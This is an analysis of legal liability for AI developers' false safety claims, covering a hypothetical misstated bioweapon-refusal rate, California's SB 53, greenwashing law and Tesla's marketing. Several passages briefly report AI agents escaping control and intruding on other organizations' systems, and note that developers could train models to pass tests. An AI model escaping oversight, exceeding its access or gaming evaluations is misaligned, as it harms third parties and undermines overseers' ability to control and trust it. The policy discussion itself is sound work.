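A subscriber who sued could easily show that the page was misleading once she had the second test report. She would find it harder to show that she had relied on the page and lost money as a result, because most subscribers never opened it and few people choose a chatbot for its refusal to help with biological weapons.

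Even if the court let all the Californian subscribers sue together, the amount at stake would be small. If the false claim made the service seem worth 50 cents a month more to each subscriber, they would have overpaid by a total of $1.2 million a year.

A university that bought the model for its laboratories might be a better plaintiff. If its purchasing rules required a block rate of at least 95%, its records would show that the claimed 99% met the requirement and that the actual 88% would not have. A competitor that lost the same contract could also use those records to show that it lost the sale because of the false figure.

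### The SB 53 case

The claim clearly falls within SB 53's ban, since safeguards against helping with biological weapons are part of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Larkfield would have difficulty using the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because its own test contradicted the claim. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the legislature added that exception late, so Larkfield couldn't have raised it under an earlier version of the bill.

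Larkfield's best defense is probably that the omission wasn't material to catastrophic risk. If reviewers decided that 45 of the 48 conversations had produced only textbook material, which SB 53 doesn't count, three of the 400, or 0.75%, would be relevant to catastrophic risk. The state could reply that the page counted blocked requests, not dangerous answers. It would also insist that Larkfield regrade the first test the same way. The outcome would probably depend on the graders' notes on those 48 conversations.

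The attorney general might find one to three violations. The first is the figure on the launch page, and repeating it in the registration statement could be another. Larkfield's transparency report could be a third if it omitted the second test and that test was part of a risk assessment the report had to summarize.

One to three violations would cost Larkfield at most $1 million to $3 million. The same California State Assembly analysis shows that the maximum penalty was once $10 million per violation, or $30 million for three.

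### If the second test came after launch

Suppose instead that Larkfield finished the second test in April, a month after the launch. A fraud claim over the March page would almost certainly fail, because nobody at the company knew of a worse result at the time. The FTC and UCL cases would be weaker but could survive, since a test of single prompts does not support a claim about all requests.

Under SB 53, Larkfield would have a serious good-faith defense for March, but would lose that defense if it left the page unchanged after April. It could reasonably take a week to check the new result before correcting the page, but not three months. The transparency report would no longer be a problem, because SB 53 requires it by the model's release and doesn't require Larkfield to add later results until it releases a new or substantially modified model. The likely maximum would fall from three violations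 to two.

The change wouldn't help Larkfield much against people who bought shares in the offering, because the company still had the second result when it filed in July. Even if it had run that test after the offering, the 99% figure could have been a false statement of fact when the registration statement took effect, whether or not anyone had measured the true rate.

### If the page disclosed both results

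If the launch page had given both figures with equal prominence, nearly all of these claims would fail. A plaintiff would have to find some other fault, such as unrealistic conversations or a third test with a worse result. Larkfield would also need to put both figures in the registration statement, because buyers can sue over that document even if the launch page was accurate.

Disclosing the second result only in a linked system card would help less. An attorney general could still argue that the page's net impression was misleading, since a reader has no reason to look for a caveat to a plain "99%". But the card would be good evidence that Larkfield wasn't trying to hide anything, which would help its defense against charges of fraud and charges under SB 53.

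### A version Larkfield could publish

A safer claim would report both tests together, describe what the company tested and name the version of the model, so that the claim stays true after an update. If Larkfield thinks that publishing the 88% figure would encourage misuse, it should remove the 99% figure as well. Otherwise, provided that it has no other test with a much worse result, it could publish this:

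> In February 2026, we tested version 1.0 of our model on two sets of requests for help with biological weapons. Its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 single prompts (99%) and 352 of 400 realistic conversations (88%). We designed and graded both tests ourselves. Results may differ for other requests and later versions.

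## Whether liability makes developers' safety claims more truthful

Nobody seems to have measured whether the threat of liability makes AI developers more truthful about safety. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California sued OpenAI only in November 2026. The best evidence comes from companies' environmental claims, which are also hard for customers to check and often concern harm to people who aren't customers. It suggests that companies respond to lawsuits mostly by changing what they say.

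### The case that liability works

Enforcing truth-in-advertising law needs no new agency, because the FTC, state attorneys general and the National Advertising Division already handle misleading claims. In *AI Washing and the Law*, Laura Protzmann, an attorney at the Division, writes that regulators, competitors and litigators now treat exaggerated AI claims as a high-priority target. Lawsuits over misleading claims can also succeed. According to Thomson Reuters, plaintiffs win about 70% of those over climate claims, although they presumably choose strong cases.

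The law is most effective against specific claims. Some companies advertised AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested leading tools and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also warned that companies could face civil suits if they don't specify which mistakes their tools avoid. A company that heeded this warning would replace "hallucination-free" with a narrower claim, such as "every citation links to a real case", which would help a lawyer choose a tool.

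Lawsuits also bring out internal records, sometimes for use in a different case. Executives who know this have a good reason to check a safety claim before approving it. According to Andhov's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*, Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind". Florida alleges that company documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people to commit crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. The complaint's portrayal of Altman draws on testimony from Elon Musk's separate suit against OpenAI. OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for minors, such as an age-prediction tool.

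### The case that it doesn't

The customers who read a safety claim often aren't the people at risk. A company that buys a coding model may not care whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital, so a developer caught exaggerating that safeguard might lose few sales. An attorney general could still sue, but would first have to find out about the exaggeration.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that frontier developers are so opaque that outsiders often can't assess whether their safety claims are true. It recommends that developers document how they manage risk, and argues that this would reduce the liability of responsible ones. That argument is only partly convincing, because a record that shows a company was careful can also show that it knew about a problem.

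*From Principles to Rules* (2024) described the risks of frontier AI as poorly understood and many safety practices as new, so a state may also struggle to prove that a safety claim is false. The FTC's substantiation rule avoids much of this problem.

Penalties may be too small to deter false claims. Suppose a false claim earns a developer $50 million and has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million for the developer to expect to lose money by making the claim, but SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

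Bad publicity could cost much more than the fine. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.34% over three days when advocacy groups accused companies of misleading environmental or social claims. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $3.4 billion. But investors in AI may not react this way. Anthropic disclosed before its share sale that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, and its shares still rose on the first day of trading.

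Officials may also enforce the law selectively. In its *Public Comment re* the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy, the Cato Institute, a think tank, accuses the agency of exaggerating some of AI companies' promises and minimizing others. If companies believe that enforcement depends on politics, they may worry more about pleasing the current administration than about accuracy.

### Whether SB 53 makes developers say less

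A developer can avoid making false statements about safety by saying nothing. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by tlevin, one reader argued that company staff would be safer not discussing catastrophic risk, because the state might find any statement about it misleading. One reply was that SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. tlevin added that developers have to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. The first commenter answered that these duties don't apply to podcasts and blog posts, where staff would still have a reason to keep quiet.

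Plaintiffs can also use accurate warnings against developers. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's candor as a risk because its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". The four nonprofits that sued in November quoted such statements by Amodei and Altman.

So far, though, developers haven't stopped talking publicly about safety. Amodei made sweeping promises about safety in November, and OpenAI has disclosed dozens of incidents in which it lost control of agents. Developers have more clearly weakened their commitments than reduced their disclosures.

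Some of this happened before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law can't explain it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That month, it also revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's changes fit the objection better. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause and introduced a safety roadmap of public goals instead of hard commitments. But Anthropic mainly blamed competition for the change, and it promised to publish regular risk reports. Its compliance framework is probably thin more because SB 53 requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish than because of the ban on false statements, since a framework with fewer commitments is easier to comply with.

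OpenAI reinterpreted an awkward commitment in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers learned which safeguards were missing, but the commitment became weaker. Two companies' decisions over about a year are thin evidence, but they suggest that developers are more likely to respond to SB 53 by weakening their promises than by saying nothing.

### Canada's greenwashing law

Canada provides a clearer example of liability leading companies to say less. In June 2024, it began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law didn't specify. Companies had to prove their claims and faced large penalties if they couldn't.

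Some companies responded by removing climate information from their websites, according to *Ottawa's ban on 'greenwashing' has already put a chill on climate disclosure*, a critical commentary published by CTV News. Royal Bank later abandoned a goal of $500 billion in sustainable investments and said the law limited what it could report, according to a briefing note from the Smith School of Business. These reactions came before any private plaintiff had used the new right, which began in June 2025, to take such claims to Canada's Competition Tribunal. Norton Rose Fulbright found that nobody had used it by late that year.

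Activists instead saw the deletions as proof that greenwashing was rampant, according to Corporate Knights' *Canada’s new greenwashing ban rattles fossil fuel industry*. Both sides could be right, because a lawyer worried about liability will delete accurate but poorly documented claims along with false ones. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the deleted claims were true.

John Pecman, a former head of Canada's Competition Bureau, blamed the law's design. In *Greenwashing Provision Has No Place in New Competition Act* (2025), he complained that legislators had added the provision late, without meaningful consultation, and had left the methodology unspecified. The government eventually acknowledged in its budget that the rules were "having the opposite of the desired effect", CKOM reported.

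In March 2026, Canada removed the methodology requirement and the right of private parties to take claims about a company's business to the tribunal under that provision. According to KPMG (2026), companies still have to substantiate their claims and bear the burden of proof, but the change may increase uncertainty because they no longer have any benchmark. Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada had opposed the change, warning in Unpublished's *Feds to remove rule that companies must back up climate claims* that companies would make up their own definitions.

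An AI law that required "recognized" methods for every safety claim would probably have the same problem, since researchers haven't agreed on any for the most serious risks.

### How lawsuits changed what companies say and do

In the United States, after a company was sued over its environmental disclosures, executives at other companies in its industry kept talking about the environment on earnings calls but switched to statements that were harder to check. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) reports this finding. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?*, the researchers found 97 environmental lawsuits, of which 26 concerned disclosure and seven suited the study. They compared companies in the sued company's narrow industry with others in the same broad sector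 for two years before and two years after each suit, using 23,054 quarterly observations.

On average, 25.5% of the words executives used about the environment came from sentences about the future. After a lawsuit, that share rose by about 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, relative to the comparison group. Companies also talked about more distant dates, became more likely to publish emissions targets, and became less likely to disclose past emissions. The study found no evidence that the companies' emissions changed.

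The published version of *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether companies said less overall, but robust evidence that they talked more about the future. The researchers' explanation is that someone can check last year's emissions now, but nobody can show that a company missed a 2050 target until 2050. Three of the seven suits involved Exxon, but the result held when the researchers kept only the first of these.

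An AI developer that reacted the same way would replace "our safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 attacks" with "we are working toward safeguards that block every attack", which sounds more ambitious but gives customers less information.

Other research also suggests that lawsuits do little to change the conduct of companies that weren't sued. Eliet-Doillet (2024) examined climate lawsuits filed from 2012 to 2019 and found little evidence that other companies disciplined themselves. The study also found no significant average effect on the defendants' emissions, although defendants did cut them when a case attracted investors' attention.

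Publicity may therefore matter more than the lawsuit itself. Brendel and colleagues studied 1,212 accusations that 329 advocacy groups made against 287 listed companies between 2011 and 2022. Companies responded publicly to only 10% of them. But those accused of misleading climate claims cut their direct emissions by an estimated 12% compared with companies that weren't accused, although emissions elsewhere in their supply chains rose enough to cancel out the reduction. A developer could similarly move its riskiest tests to a contractor and truthfully report fewer incidents in its own laboratory. The study was observational, so other pressures on the accused companies might explain part of the result.

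### How far mandatory disclosure helps

If companies respond to lawsuits by saying less or being vaguer, the obvious remedy is to require them to disclose certain facts. SB 53 does this only in part. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that companies have to describe what they are doing, not prove that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that a developer could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. No large developer has put it so bluntly, perhaps because it would be embarrassing.

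Even a weak disclosure rule may help outsiders catch false claims. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,939 companies in 53 countries that introduced mandatory environmental, social and governance reporting at different times. After the rules began, the chance that media or other outside sources would flag a company for a misleading claim in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9%.

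The researchers think recorded incidents increased after disclosure became mandatory because outsiders caught more of the misleading claims, not because the rules led companies to make more of them. The increase was concentrated among large companies and in countries with effective media and civil society, where lying is riskiest. This explanation is plausible, though nobody can count the claims that went uncaught. Share prices also fell further after each incident than they had before the rules, so companies had more to lose.

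Mandatory reports can still be vague. In *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) used a language model to classify sentences in the sustainability reports of 50 of the largest companies in the eurozone. After a new EU reporting rule took effect, the median share of climate commitments that lacked specifics rose from 55.0% to 59.2%. The companies also wrote more about risks relative to opportunities. The study had no control group and covered only one year under the new rule, so it can't establish that the rule caused either change.

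Requiring companies to report numbers seems to work better. *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,731 American companies from 2007 to 2022 and found a notable reduction in greenwashing after the federal government began requiring emissions reports. A company that has to report tons of carbon dioxide has less room for vague wording than one that has to describe its "approach". SB 53 mostly requires descriptions. Large developers must also summarize the results of their risk assessments, but they choose the tests, so readers can't easily compare companies.

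### Tesla's marketing in California

Tesla's dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is perhaps the best example of a regulator changing how a technology company describes an automated system. Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, although drivers must supervise both systems. The DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers, began investigating in 2021 and by late 2023 was accusing Tesla of false advertising. Tesla replied that the agency had known about the names for years and was violating the company's free speech rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

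An administrative law judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and recommended suspending its manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The judge called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

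Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing in time to avoid a suspension, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. But it also sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused. According to Electrek, a poll by Tesla's own expert had found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

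The threat of a suspension worked because Tesla could not have sold cars in California for a month. European regulators had even more power over Full Self-Driving because Tesla needed their approval to offer it. Tesla dropped the name in Europe in October 2026 to help get that approval, according to *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the system is now "Tesla Assisted Driving" there but still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

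This suggests that regulators can make marketing more accurate, but AI developers don't need a license to release a model in California, so the state can't make the same threat to them. The case was also unusually easy to prove, since anyone could see that the cars needed a driver. Even so, the Autopilot marketing didn't change until nearly five years after the investigation began, and a frontier developer would replace its model many times in that period.

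### How false claims come to light

California will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers comply with SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Whistleblowers are especially important for claims about internal tests and monitoring, which outsiders can't observe. But Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that the law's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A marketing employee who knew a launch post was false would have to rely on older, more general protections.

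Employees also have financial reasons to stay silent, because many own shares in the company they would be reporting. California's SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, so an employee of a listed developer has more financial reason to report a false safety claim to the SEC than to California.

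Outside testers can check claims about products anyone can use, which is how researchers tested the legal research tools. Testers can find out whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not whether staff watched it during training or whether the developer left out a worse test result.

Incident reports could help fill that gap, but SB 53 keeps them confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized annual summary, so customers and journalists won't be able to compare a particular developer's incidents with its advertising. The summary usually won't include an agent's escape if it caused no harm, because late amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

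Attorneys general can subpoena the records, but they need a reason to look. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face noticed the attack and gave them one. If the agents had escaped without touching another company's computers, California might never have asked what OpenAI meant by constant oversight. Liability is therefore least likely to correct claims about dangers that haven't yet caused visible harm.

### Audits and standards of proof

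Independent audits would make false claims easier to catch before an accident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required these audits starting in 2030, to give an AI auditing industry time to develop. The final law does not require them.

The Evolv case shows why it matters who controls the auditor. Good experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. California could similarly charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. An auditor could reliably confirm that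 a developer ran a test and reported all the results, but might not be able to tell whether the test measured the danger.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests encouraging developers to volunteer for outside oversight by protecting those that join from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Consumer protection law would still apply, so a developer that lied about what its overseers had found could face a deception suit. But some people injured through misuse would lose the right to sue the developer for damages.

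A more ambitious proposal would require developers to prove that a model is safe enough before they release it. They could do this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Later amendments appear to have removed those requirements. They would have protected the public more than a rule about statements, but courts would have had to decide what was reasonable while experts still disagreed.

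A standard of proof that covered only safety claims would be easier to apply. California could extend the terms of Texas's settlement with Pieces to every large developer. Any developer that advertised a safety percentage would then have to publish the test, the model version, the number of failures and any worse results for the same safeguard. To stop developers from avoiding the rule by publishing no percentages, the state could also require all of them to report results on a common set of tests. It would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.
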